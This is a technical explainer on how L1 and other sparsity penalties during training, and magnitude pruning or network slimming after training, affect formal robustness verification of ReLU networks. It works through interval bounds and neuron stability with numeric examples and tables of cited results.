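# Sparsity penalties during training and pruning after training as ways to make neural networks verifiable

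## What it means to verify a network, and how zeros can help

Verifying a neural network means proving that the trained network's output has a stated property for every input in a given region, or finding a counterexample, an input in that region for which the property fails. Unlike testing, a proof covers even the inputs that nobody tried. Verification can require a prohibitive amount of computation for large networks, so some researchers have tried to change the network instead of the verifier. One such change is to make the network sparse, with many of its weights exactly zero or whole neurons removed.

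Zeros come about in two ways. A sparsity penalty is a term in the training loss that pushes weights towards zero while the network learns. Post-training pruning deletes weights or neurons once training has finished. Many methods do both, which makes it hard to say which of the two did the work. To judge them, one has to know what a verifier computes and where a zero enters the computation. (The word "verifiable" also has a cryptographic sense, not meant here, in which Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson (2025), in *TeleSparse*, use it: a proof that somebody ran a network's computation correctly.)

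### The robustness question

A feed-forward network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, plus a constant called the bias, to get a number z. In the networks discussed here, it then applies the ReLU function, y = max(z, 0), which leaves a positive z unchanged and turns a negative z into 0. The neuron is "on" when z is positive and "off" when z is negative. The last layer has no ReLU and produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Convolutional layers, the usual choice for images, also fit this description, because each is equivalent to an ordinary layer in which most weights are zero by design and the rest repeat.

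Most of the literature studies local robustness. A network is locally robust at a correctly classified image if the correct class keeps the highest score throughout a region around it. This region contains every image that differs from the original by at most epsilon, the perturbation radius, in any pixel. For each wrong class, a verifier can look for the smallest value, within the region, of the correct class's score minus the wrong one's. If all these minima are positive, the image is robust at that radius. For a digit from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the region is a box in 784 dimensions, and no amount of sampling can check every point in it.

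### Complete and incomplete verifiers

Without ReLUs, a network would be a single linear function, and we could answer the question by solving a linear program, a routine kind of optimisation problem. ReLUs make the problem harder because each neuron that is on for some images in the region and off for others splits it into two cases, so k such neurons give up to 2^k combinations.

A complete verifier settles every query, given enough time. Most current ones use branch and bound, which *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes as a search tree. At the root, the verifier computes bounds on every neuron and on the output, using a method that is quick to compute. If the bounds already exclude a violation, the property holds. If not, the verifier picks an undecided ReLU, splits the problem into one branch with the neuron on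 and one with it off, and computes new bounds for each. A branch closes when its bounds rule out a violation. The search stops when every branch has closed, which proves the property, or when the verifier finds an actual counterexample.

An incomplete verifier skips the tree and replaces the set of outputs the network can produce with a larger set that is easier to describe. If the larger set contains no violation, the proof is sound; otherwise the result is "unknown", and the image may or may not be robust. This is faster than searching the tree. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), leading verifiers usually give sound but incomplete results when scaled to large networks. Branch and bound, a complete method, also runs an incomplete verifier at every node of its tree.

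Experiments summarise all this with verified accuracy (also called provable or certified accuracy), the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust within a time limit. Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) points out that verified accuracy is a lower bound on the true share of robust inputs, while accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound. A robust network can therefore have low verified accuracy because the verifier often runs out of time. When a sparse network has higher verified accuracy than a dense one, it may be more robust, easier to verify, or both.

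### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample in a given region is NP-complete, a result usually credited to Guy Katz and colleagues in 2017. This means that a computer can check a proposed counterexample in polynomial time, and that every other problem in NP can be translated into this one. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem is hard even for networks with just one layer and simple specifications. The expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that the problem is in NP for all piecewise linear activation functions and supplies a polynomial bound that an earlier argument had lacked.

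Verification does not necessarily take exponential time just because it is NP-complete. Whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms is an open question (P versus NP), and NP-completeness describes the worst case, not a typical network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 networks that encode random logic formulas from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, with up to 100 variables. Four of the competing tools solved all 100.

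So a network may be easy to verify, but no theorem guarantees it. Experiments are needed to determine whether zeros make verification easier.

### Writing a ReLU as a mixed-integer program

The clearest way to see what a single neuron costs is the encoding that Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake used for the complete verifier in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables may take only whole values. The weighted sums in a network are linear already, so only the ReLUs need work. Suppose the verifier knows a lower bound l and an upper bound u on z for all inputs in the region, with l < 0 < u. It then replaces y = max(z, 0) by four inequalities and one new variable a:

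- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a)
- y ≤ u·a
- a is either 0 or 1

When a = 1, the third line becomes y ≤ z. Combined with y ≥ z, this gives y = z, so the neuron is on. When a = 0, the fourth line becomes y ≤ 0. Combined with y ≥ 0, this gives y = 0, so the neuron is off. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) presents this encoding as an improvement on older ones, whose either-or clauses produced too many branches in large or deep networks.

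If l is positive, z is positive everywhere in the region. Then a = 0 is impossible, since it would require both y ≤ 0 and y ≥ z > 0, so a = 1 and the constraints reduce to y = z. If u is negative, a = 1 is impossible, since it would require y ≤ u < 0 while y ≥ 0, so a = 0 and the constraints reduce to y = 0. In both cases a is fixed, and the verifier can drop it. The borderline cases l = 0 and u = 0 lead to the same two equations. A neuron of this kind is called stable because it stays on, or stays off, for every input in the region. All other neurons are unstable, and each adds an integer variable on which the verifier may have to branch.

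Incomplete verifiers also benefit from stable neurons. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, and *Identifying Critical Neurons in ANN Architectures using Mixed Integer Programming* (2020) stresses that its quality depends heavily on how tight l and u are. Eliminating a shows why. The two upper limits on y meet at a = (z − l)/(u − l), which leaves y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), a straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The true ReLU lies below that line, and the gap is widest at z = 0, where it equals −l·u/(u − l). For bounds of −0.1 and 0.1, the gap is 0.05. A stable neuron has no gap, because its ReLU is linear between its bounds.

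These gaps add up from layer to layer. Choosing better lines for each neuron cannot close them, because relaxing neurons one at a time has a built-in limit on precision. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, bounded a few selected neurons jointly and solved 49% more queries than the unmodified version of their verifier on small MNIST networks. Bounding every neuron jointly would be tighter still, but would take too much computation.

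### Where the bounds come from

Everything so far depends on l and u. The cheapest way to get them is interval arithmetic, which works forward from the input, one layer at a time. Describe the interval of each input value by its centre and its radius, and collect these in two vectors, mu and r. A layer computes z = Wx + b, where W is the matrix of weights and b the vector of biases. Any x in the box is mu + d, where each entry of d lies between −r and r, so

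z = (W·mu + b) + W·d.

The first part is fixed. The second is largest, for a given neuron, when every entry of d sits at whichever end of its range matches the sign of the weight, and then it equals the sum of |weight| times radius. It is smallest at the opposite ends, where it equals minus the same sum. The interval for z therefore has

- centre W·mu + b
- radius |W|·r, where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value.

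In the first layer, every input has radius epsilon, so the radius of a neuron's interval is epsilon times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The verifier then applies the ReLU by replacing any negative endpoint with 0, and the resulting intervals form the input box for the next layer. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) uses this recursion to compute the bounds for a mixed-integer encoding.

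The interval is exact for a neuron in the first layer. Deeper in the network it is too wide, because interval arithmetic treats the neurons in a layer as independent even though they depend on the same inputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Let x1 and x2 range over [−1, 1], and let y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2. The sum y1 + y2 equals 2·x1, so it stays within [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic gives y1 and y2 the range [−2, 2] each and adds these ranges to get [−4, 4], twice the true width.

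In the third layer of Xiao and colleagues' MNIST networks, plain interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable neurons by 128.5%, and a more careful version overestimated it by up to 36.8%. Verifiers therefore use extra computation to get tighter bounds. CROWN, a widely used method, carries linear functions of the original input through the network instead of plain intervals, so that terms like x2 in the example can cancel. In practice, a neuron's stability helps only if the verifier can prove it.

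### One neuron, three weights

A neuron in the first layer has three inputs, each at 0.5, and epsilon is 0.1. Its weights are 0.6, −0.4 and −0.05, and its bias is 0.028. The centre of its interval is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.028 = 0.103, and the radius is 0.1 × 1.05 = 0.105. The neuron is unstable because the interval, [−0.002, 0.208], extends just below zero.

Deleting the smallest weight, −0.05, moves the centre to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.028 = 0.128 and reduces the radius to 0.1. The new interval is [0.028, 0.228], so the neuron is stable and the verifier needs one fewer integer variable.

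If the last weight is positive instead, at +0.05, and the bias is −0.022, the starting interval is again [−0.002, 0.208]. Deleting the weight now moves the centre down to 0.078, and the interval becomes [−0.022, 0.178]. The neuron is still unstable, and zero lies further inside its interval. With a bias of −0.008, the deletion makes a stable neuron unstable, because its interval changes from [0.012, 0.222] to [−0.008, 0.192].

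| Last weight | Bias | Interval before deletion | Interval after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.028 | [−0.002, 0.208], unstable | [0.028, 0.228], stable |
| +0.05 | −0.022 | [−0.002, 0.208], unstable | [−0.022, 0.178], unstable |
| +0.05 | −0.008 | [0.012, 0.222], stable | [−0.008, 0.192], unstable |

Deleting a connection narrows the neuron's interval whenever the input on that connection can vary, because the sum of absolute weights loses a term. It also shifts the interval by the deleted weight times the centre of its input's range. Here the narrowing takes 0.005 off each side, while the shift is 0.025, five times as much. When inputs cannot be negative, as with pixel brightness or the outputs of earlier ReLUs, deleting a negative weight pushes the neuron towards "on" and deleting a positive one pushes it towards "off". Whether that helps depends on where the interval was before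 the deletion. Further training will move it again.

The example also shows that a neuron can be stable without zeros. At an epsilon of 0.09, the original neuron is stable with all three of its weights, and shrinking the weights and the bias in suitable proportions would also have worked. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake found that adversarial training alone, which trains a network on inputs perturbed by an attack, significantly increased the number of provably stable neurons. An experiment that combines adversarial training with sparsity therefore has to separate their effects.

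### Three things zeros can do

Sparsity can reach the verifier's problem by three routes, and it is easy to run them together.

Each weighted sum is a linear constraint with one term per nonzero weight, so a zero weight anywhere in the network removes a term and makes the verifier's linear programs smaller. Xiao and colleagues give this as the reason exact verifiers benefit from sparse weights. Each step then takes less computation, but the number of branchings stays the same.

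A neuron can be removed from the verification problem when all its incoming weights are zero, because its output is then constant, or when all its outgoing weights are zero, because nothing depends on its output. Removing the neuron also removes its ReLU and any integer variable used to encode it. Scattered zeros rarely make this possible. If each weight independently had a 90% chance of being zero, the probability that a neuron with 100 inputs had only zero incoming weights would be about 1 in 38,000. Pruning whole neurons, rather than individual weights, removes them directly.

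The difference also matters for memory. The strongest current verifiers tune one slope per ReLU and store these slopes for every subproblem they handle in parallel. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured memory use for an MNIST network with about 1.5 megabytes of weights. The slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes, and the weights took up less than 0.1% of peak memory. Zero weights in the neurons that remain can therefore save almost no storage in such a verifier.

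**Having fewer unstable neurons** is potentially the largest gain, since it reduces the branching itself. Xiao and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 need branching, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need it, and they added a separate term to the training loss to reward stability. Conversely, Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen contributed a program to the 2026 competition that makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it to have more unstable neurons while computing exactly the same function.

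Zero weights do not guarantee this gain, as the three-weight neuron showed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also argue in *Linearity Grafting* that sparse weights in general need not produce stable neurons, especially in convolutional networks. Measuring only sparsity and verification time is therefore not enough to distinguish these routes, though also counting the unstable neurons helps.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

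The yearly competition gives the best picture of the current scale of verification. The winning tool in 2026 was α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation on a graphics processor with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows the best result of any tool on some of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues report.

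| Networks | Parameters | Queries | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 39 |
| Binarized networks, traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 32 | 20 | 12 |
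| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, and the winner proved every query about it, but some of those queries allow changes to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. The lattice networks have only two inputs and their weight matrices are mostly zeros, so a count of 67 million parameters is little indication of the work involved. No tool proved any property of the binarized networks, which restrict weights to +1 and −1. The rates for the two sets of residual networks are not verified accuracies, because the organisers of those benchmarks first removed the images that a simple bound method could already verify.

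One object-detection benchmark in the competition uses a network trained adversarially with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values. The winner proved 66 of 72 queries about this network. The benchmark has no version of the network trained without the penalty, so we can't tell how much the penalty contributed.

Strict proofs of this kind are still out of reach for language models of useful size. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a check of next-word predictions on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor chosen by experiment. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples at a radius of 0.002, but testing exposed some false certificates. Raising the factor to 2 removed those and lowered the share certified to 40%. Tuning the factor until tests find no more errors provides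 useful evidence, but it does not prove the result for every input.

The limits are clearest for networks that researchers trained specifically for verification. Konstantin Kaulen contributed six image classifiers produced by certified training, which uses a loss computed from guaranteed output bounds to make robustness easier to prove. The winner settled 38 of 60 queries about these networks, which were chosen to be difficult. Kaulen had also run α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Two of the six networks differ in width but share a training method, a radius of 2/255 and a dataset, CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

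| CIFAR-10 network, epsilon 2/255 | Standard accuracy | Verified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional network | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| The same, wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The wider network classifies more images correctly but has lower verified accuracy. If every image on which the verifier timed out were robust, the wider network's true robust accuracy would be 74.61%, compared with at most 72.62% for the narrower one. The wider network may well be the more robust of the two, but the verifier ran out of time before it could determine this.

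## How a sparsity penalty and pruning each remove weights

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network fits its training data. A sparsity penalty affects every step, while post-training pruning changes the weights only after training ends.

### The L1 penalty and the soft threshold

Suppose the loss, as a function of one weight w, is (h/2)(w − a)^2. The best value is then a, and the curvature h determines how fast the loss rises as w moves away from it. Most smooth losses look roughly like this near a minimum. The L1 penalty adds lambda·|w|, where lambda sets its strength, so training now minimises

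(h/2)(w − a)^2 + lambda·|w|.

For positive w the slope is h(w − a) + lambda, which is zero at w = a − lambda/h. This solution counts only if it is positive, that is, if a is larger than lambda/h. Negative weights work the same way with the signs reversed. If |a| is at most lambda/h, neither side has a solution and the minimum sits exactly at w = 0, where |w| has its kink. One formula, the soft threshold, covers all of these cases:

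w = sign(a)·max(|a| − lambda/h, 0).

The L1 penalty sets small weights to zero and moves every other weight towards zero by the same amount, lambda/h. The L2 (squared) penalty, (lambda/2)w^2, gives w = h·a/(h + lambda). It shrinks all weights by the same factor and produces no zeros, because its slope falls to zero as w approaches 0, while the L1 penalty's slope stays at lambda.

Magnitude pruning, by contrast, sets every weight below a cut-off to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, regardless of h. Suppose one weight has a = 0.3 and h = 0.2, and another has a = 0.09 and h = 4. An L1 penalty of 0.1 removes the first and shrinks the second to 0.065, while pruning below 0.1 removes the second and keeps the first. Deleting a weight adds (h/2)a^2 to the loss, which is 0.009 for the first and 0.0162 for the second, so here the penalty removes the weight whose deletion raises the loss less. With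 other numbers it could remove the wrong one, because it ranks weights by h·|a| rather than by the increase in loss.

### Three weights with the same zero

A neuron in the first layer has trained weights 0.8, 0.3 and 0.05, and the loss has h = 1 for each weight separately. The table compares an L1 penalty of 0.1 with pruning weights below 0.1. The radius is calculated with an epsilon of 0.1.

| | Weights | Interval radius | Added loss |
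|---|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | 0.8, 0.3, 0.05 | 0.115 | 0 |
| L1 penalty | 0.7, 0.2, 0 | 0.090 | 0.01125 |
| Pruning | 0.8, 0.3, 0 | 0.110 | 0.00125 |

Both methods set the same weight to zero, but the penalty narrows the interval five times as much as pruning does. The zeroed weight accounts for only 0.005 of the penalty's 0.025 reduction in radius. The other 0.020 comes from shrinking the two remaining weights, which is also why the penalty adds nine times as much loss. A penalized network may therefore be easier to verify mostly because its remaining weights are smaller, rather than because it is sparse.

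This advantage disappears if training continues without the penalty and with the third weight held at zero, because the remaining weights return to 0.8 and 0.3 and the two networks become identical. Researchers testing penalties should therefore report whether the penalty stayed on during any later training.

### Why gradient descent misses zero

The soft threshold describes the exact minimum, which ordinary training does not reach. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts from each weight the slope of the loss times a small number, the learning rate. The L1 penalty's slope is lambda or −lambda however small the weight is, so near zero each step is about the learning rate times lambda, and the weight jumps back and forth across zero.

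Kumar (2024) proves this in *GD doesn't make the cut* for a loss consisting only of the L1 penalty. From random starting values, every weight stays nonzero with probability 1 and ends up alternating between two values. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a lambda of 1, a weight that starts at 0.5053 ends up alternating between 0.0053 and −0.0047. With a lambda of 100, it alternates between 0.5053 and −0.4947, so the stronger penalty leaves a larger weight. Reducing the learning rate makes the jumps smaller but doesn't remove them.

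Kumar also trained VGG-16, a large convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with an L1 penalty and a learning rate of 0.003. With a weak penalty (the paper gives lambda as both 0.0002 and 0.002), more than 90% of the weights ended up below 0.00001 in absolute value. With a lambda of 2, fewer than 0.2% did. The length of the jumps probably explains most of this difference. With a lambda of 2, each jump is 0.003 × 2 = 0.006, which is 600 times the cut-off, while the weak penalty's jumps are shorter than the cut-off. A lambda of 2 is also far stronger than usual, so the result is a reason to avoid extreme settings and cut-offs smaller than the jumps, but it doesn't show that L1 penalties fail at ordinary strengths.

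Automatic differentiation also makes it harder to keep weights at exactly zero. *Simpler Methods Work Better for L1 Penalized Logistic Models and Large Datasets* (2026) explains that it returns sign(w) as the slope of |w|, which is 0 at w = 0. The penalty would therefore exert no pull on a weight that landed on zero, and the data would move it off again. But at w = 0, any slope between −lambda and lambda is valid for the penalty. Choosing the one that brings the total slope closest to zero keeps the weight at zero as long as the data's pull is weaker than lambda.

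Other methods also produce exact zeros. *A Proximal Algorithm for Network Slimming* (2023) alternates gradient descent with an explicit soft threshold. In *spred*, Ziyin and Wang (2022) rewrite the L1-penalized problem so that ordinary gradient descent can solve it. They replace w with a product u·v and put a squared penalty on u and v. The smallest value of (u^2 + v^2)/2 for a given product is |w|, so the smooth penalty acts as an L1 penalty. Ziyin and Wang describe earlier attempts to compress networks with L1 penalties as unsuccessful.

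Most training with a sparsity penalty uses none of these methods. It ends by setting every weight with a magnitude below a cut-off to zero, a step that *Stochastic Training of Neural Networks via Successive Convex Approximations* (2017) already described as necessary. This step is magnitude pruning, so an experiment that seems to compare a penalty with pruning usually compares pruning after a penalty with pruning alone.

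### Magnitude pruning and the training that follows it

The standard way to prune a network, described by Han, Tran and colleagues in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015), is to train it, delete the unimportant connections, and train the remaining ones further. They cut AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, and VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million, with no loss of accuracy. They also combined pruning with penalties during training, comparing L1 and L2. L1 did better only before retraining, and L2 gave the best results overall.

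The last step, fine-tuning, usually continues from the trained values with a small learning rate. Iterative magnitude pruning with weight rewinding, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin introduced, replaces it with a loop:

1. Record the random initial weights, then train the network.
2. Delete a fixed share of the surviving weights, smallest first.
3. Reset the survivors to their recorded values and train again, holding the deleted weights at zero.
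4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network is sparse enough.

If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, the fraction left after k rounds is 0.8^k, which is 10.7% after ten rounds and 1.8% after eighteen. According to *Sparse Weight Averaging with Multiple Particles for Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (2023), the original version of iterative magnitude pruning loses accuracy quickly as sparsity rises, and resetting the weights to their values from shortly after the start of training fixes this. Some papers use "rewinding" only for this variant.

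It is unclear how much the resetting itself contributes. *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (Renda, Frankle and Carbin, 2020) found that weight rewinding beat fine-tuning, but so did keeping the trained weights and repeating only the original learning-rate schedule. *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification* (Savarese, Silva and Maire, 2020) compared the loop with and without resetting between rounds on ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network. The pruned network could match the dense network's accuracy with 16.7% of the weights without resetting, but needed 20.9% with it.

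Neither fine-tuning nor rewinding limits the size of the surviving weights, so their effect on a verifier's bounds is an open question. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for networks inside optimisation problems, which use the same mixed-integer encoding as a complete verifier. The average width of the neurons' intervals fell with every increase in sparsity, even after fine-tuning.

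Lastruccio and colleagues also state as a theorem that setting weights to zero, with the others fixed, never widens an interval anywhere in the network. This is true of the neuron that loses the weights, if its input ranges stay the same, but it can fail in the next layer. For example, a neuron with weights 0.6, −0.4 and −0.4, no bias, and inputs of 0.5 at an epsilon of 0.1 has the interval [−0.24, 0.04], which the ReLU clips to [0, 0.04]. Deleting the two negative weights changes the interval to [0.24, 0.36], which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so the next layer receives an input range three times as wide. Intervals did narrow in their experiments, but setting weights to zero does not guarantee this.

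Their data also show that pruning scattered weights can remove more neurons than expected by chance. In networks with 20 layers of 102 neurons, deleting 90% of the weights eliminated 42% of the integer variables. Independently placed zeros would have eliminated almost none outside the first and last layers, which suggests that the zeros clustered on particular neurons.

### Two weights that do the same job

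The three-weight example treated each weight separately, but in a real network several weights can serve the same function. Suppose the loss is (1/2)(w1 + 0.9·w2 − 1)^2, which is zero for any pair with w1 + 0.9·w2 = 1. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises them in the ratio 1 to 0.9 and stops at about (0.552, 0.497).

An L1 penalty of 0.1 gives w1 = 0.9 and w2 = 0. The penalty per unit is the same for both weights, but a unit of w1 contributes more to the sum, so using w1 alone reaches a given sum with the smallest penalty. The remaining error is 0.1, and raising w2 would lower the loss at a rate of 0.09, which is less than the penalty of 0.1. An L2 penalty would instead keep both weights nonzero, in the ratio 1 to 0.9.

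| | w1, w2 | Loss without penalty | Interval radius at epsilon 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero | 0.552, 0.497 | 0 | 0.105 |
| L1 penalty of 0.1 | 0.9, 0 | 0.005 | 0.090 |
| w2 pruned | 0.552, 0 | 0.100 | 0.055 |
| w2 pruned, then fine-tuned | 1, 0 | 0 | 0.100 |

A cut-off of 0.1 would delete neither of the normally trained weights. A rule that deletes half of them removes w2, which contributed nearly as much as the other weight, and the loss rises to 0.10. Fine-tuning then returns the loss to its value before pruning. The pruned network's interval is narrowest just before fine-tuning, when its fit is worst, so a narrow interval alone is not evidence that a network is useful.

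Here the penalty has the advantage of shifting the function of both weights onto one before the other is deleted. Fine-tuning can do the same after deletion if the remaining weights can take over, but at very high sparsity they may not be able to. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), a survey, raises this concern about networks that were dense throughout training.

### Network slimming

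Deleting a neuron deletes all its weights at once, but normal training rarely leaves a neuron whose weights are all close to zero. One solution is a group penalty, which acts on the combined size of a neuron's weights. *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming* (Liu, Li et al., 2017) presents a simpler penalty that acts on only one number per neuron.

Network slimming relies on batch normalization, a layer found in most modern convolutional networks. For each neuron, this layer subtracts the mean of the pre-activation z over a batch of training inputs, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale, gamma, and adds a learned shift, beta. Slimming adds lambda times the sum of all |gamma| to the loss. After training, it ranks the scales across the whole network, deletes the neurons with the smallest ones (say, the lowest 70%), copies the rest into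 a narrower network, and fine-tunes that network. In a convolutional layer, it scales and deletes whole channels, which are sets of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the image.

Penalizing gamma rather than the weights also matters for verification. Batch normalization divides out the size of the weights before it, so halving all of a neuron's weights leaves its output essentially unchanged. An L1 penalty on those weights can therefore make them smaller without tightening any bounds. Gamma is applied after that division, so normalization does not cancel a change in it. Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, adapted slimming to fully connected networks and merged each normalization layer into the layer before it, because some verifiers do not accept normalization layers. In the merged network, a neuron's weights are the old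 ones times gamma, divided by the standard deviation, so halving gamma with everything else fixed halves the width of the neuron's interval.

A neuron whose scale is exactly zero still outputs the constant max(beta, 0). Lastruccio and colleagues describe how to delete a constant neuron without changing the network's output, by adding the neuron's contribution to the next layer's biases. Without this correction, fine-tuning has to compensate for the missing constant.

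Liu and colleagues deleted 70% of the channels of a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, which removed 88.5% of its parameters, and the error fell from 6.34% to 6.20%. On MNIST, they cut a fully connected network's hidden layers from 500 and 300 neurons to 100 and 60, and the error rose from 1.43% to 1.49%. They had to set the cut separately for each layer of this network because a single threshold sometimes deleted a whole layer. When they repeated the procedure on CIFAR-10, penalized training still gave an error of 5.96% with 95.6% of the parameters removed, but the next cut brought the total removed to 98.3% and raised the error to 7.73% after fine-tuning.

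They also compared slimming with an earlier method that deletes the channels with the smallest weights from a normally trained network. With 88.5% of the parameters removed, the earlier method had an error of 6.88%, against 6.20% for slimming. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the earlier method had an error of 28.36%, against 26.52% for slimming, with about three quarters of the parameters removed. The penalty may not account for the entire gap, because the earlier method removed a hand-chosen share of each layer's channels while slimming used one threshold for the whole network.

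### What each approach demands in practice

*One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) notes that post-training pruning can be applied to a network that somebody else has trained. *SPRUNN* (2026) prunes after training partly for this reason, and partly because weights that are still changing don't reliably show which ones matter. Fine-tuning the pruned network still requires training data, however. A sparsity penalty requires either control over the original training or further training.

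The penalty's strength, lambda, also matters. If it is too small, the weights stay spread out, and if it is too large, the network fits the data badly. Liu and colleagues tried three values, each ten times the next, and chose a different one for their VGG network than for the two other designs.

Even a well-chosen lambda does not set the final sparsity. Savarese and colleagues could not fix it in advance with their penalty-based method, and needed several runs with different settings to cover a range of sparsities. A single run of iterative magnitude pruning produces a series of networks at known sparsities. It is less clear that a fixed target is desirable. In *Playing the Lottery With Concave Regularizers for Sparse Trainable Neural Networks*, Fracastoro, Fosson and colleagues (2025) object that a preset percentage can delete important weights or keep superfluous ones. In their method,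 a threshold gave higher accuracy than a fixed percentage.

Iterative pruning takes a lot of compute mainly because it retrains the network repeatedly. Savarese and colleagues trained for 85 epochs (passes through the training data) per round. Iterative pruning took 18 rounds, or 1,530 epochs, to match the dense VGG-16 with 1.8% of its weights. Their penalty-based method reached 1.7% in five rounds, or 425 epochs. However, pruning needed fewer epochs to cover a full range of sparsities. One long pruning run took 2,550 epochs, compared with 4,675 for eleven penalized runs done one after another.

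Some ways of pruning take less computation. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Retraining* (2021) found that retraining can be much shorter if the learning rate falls linearly. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) raises the sparsity gradually within a single training run. This second method removes weights during training without any penalty, so comparing weight removal during and after training is not the same as comparing a penalty with pruning.

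### Which keeps more accuracy at equal sparsity

Sparsity must be measured the same way in both networks when comparing them at equal sparsity. Lastruccio and colleagues give the example of a network with layers of 2, 5, 5 and 1 units and 40 weights. Deleting 20% of the weights leaves 32 weights, but deleting 20% of the hidden neurons leaves 28.

They also ran the cleanest recent test, since they applied the same pruning procedure after different penalties. They trained networks of about 50,000 parameters to approximate a function of two variables, then pruned them to several sparsities. The table shows the increase in average percentage error, in percentage points, compared with the unpruned network.

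| Penalty during training | Weight pruning: median | Weight pruning: mean | Neuron pruning: median | Neuron pruning: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 12.21 | 0.91 | 1.81 |
| L1, 0.0000005 | 0.39 | 6.74 | 0.97 | 2.77 |
| L1, 0.0001 | 8.39 | 12.35 | 5.33 | 16.78 |
| L2, 0.0000005 | 0.52 | 4.19 | 0.85 | 1.40 |
| L2, 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 1.23 | 2.06 |

A very weak L1 penalty nearly halved the typical damage from weight pruning but did not help neuron pruning. The stronger L1 penalty was much worse than none. At a strength of 0.01, both L1 and L2 penalties left the networks unable to fit the data. The L2 penalty, which produces no zeros by itself, was the safer choice, mainly because it prevented the occasional severe damage that pulls the means so far above the medians. The two L1 strengths in the table differ by a factor of 200, so a better value may lie between them. These results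 also come from regression networks with two inputs, and image classifiers could behave differently.

For classifiers, most of the evidence for penalties comes from methods that multiply each weight by a learned mask value between 0 and 1 and penalize the masks. Savarese and colleagues fixed the sparse structure at epoch 160 for every method, fine-tuned for 40 more epochs, and measured how many weights each method could remove while staying within 2% of the dense network's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

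| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | 97.5% | 80.0% |
| Magnitude pruning in gradual steps | 98.0% | 86.0% |
| Slimming, adapted to single weights | 99.0% | 85.0% |
| Penalized masks (their method) | 99.6% | 94.4% |
| Penalized masks drawn at random (an earlier method) | 18.2% | 13.6% |

The best and worst methods in this table both use penalties, so the design of the penalty matters more than whether a method uses one. On ResNet-20, slimming did no better than gradual pruning. The gaps between methods were larger on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. With 98% of the weights removed from ResNet-50, penalized masks had an accuracy of 70.0% and gradual magnitude pruning had 57.9%, though Savarese and colleagues warn that training schedules differed between methods on ImageNet.

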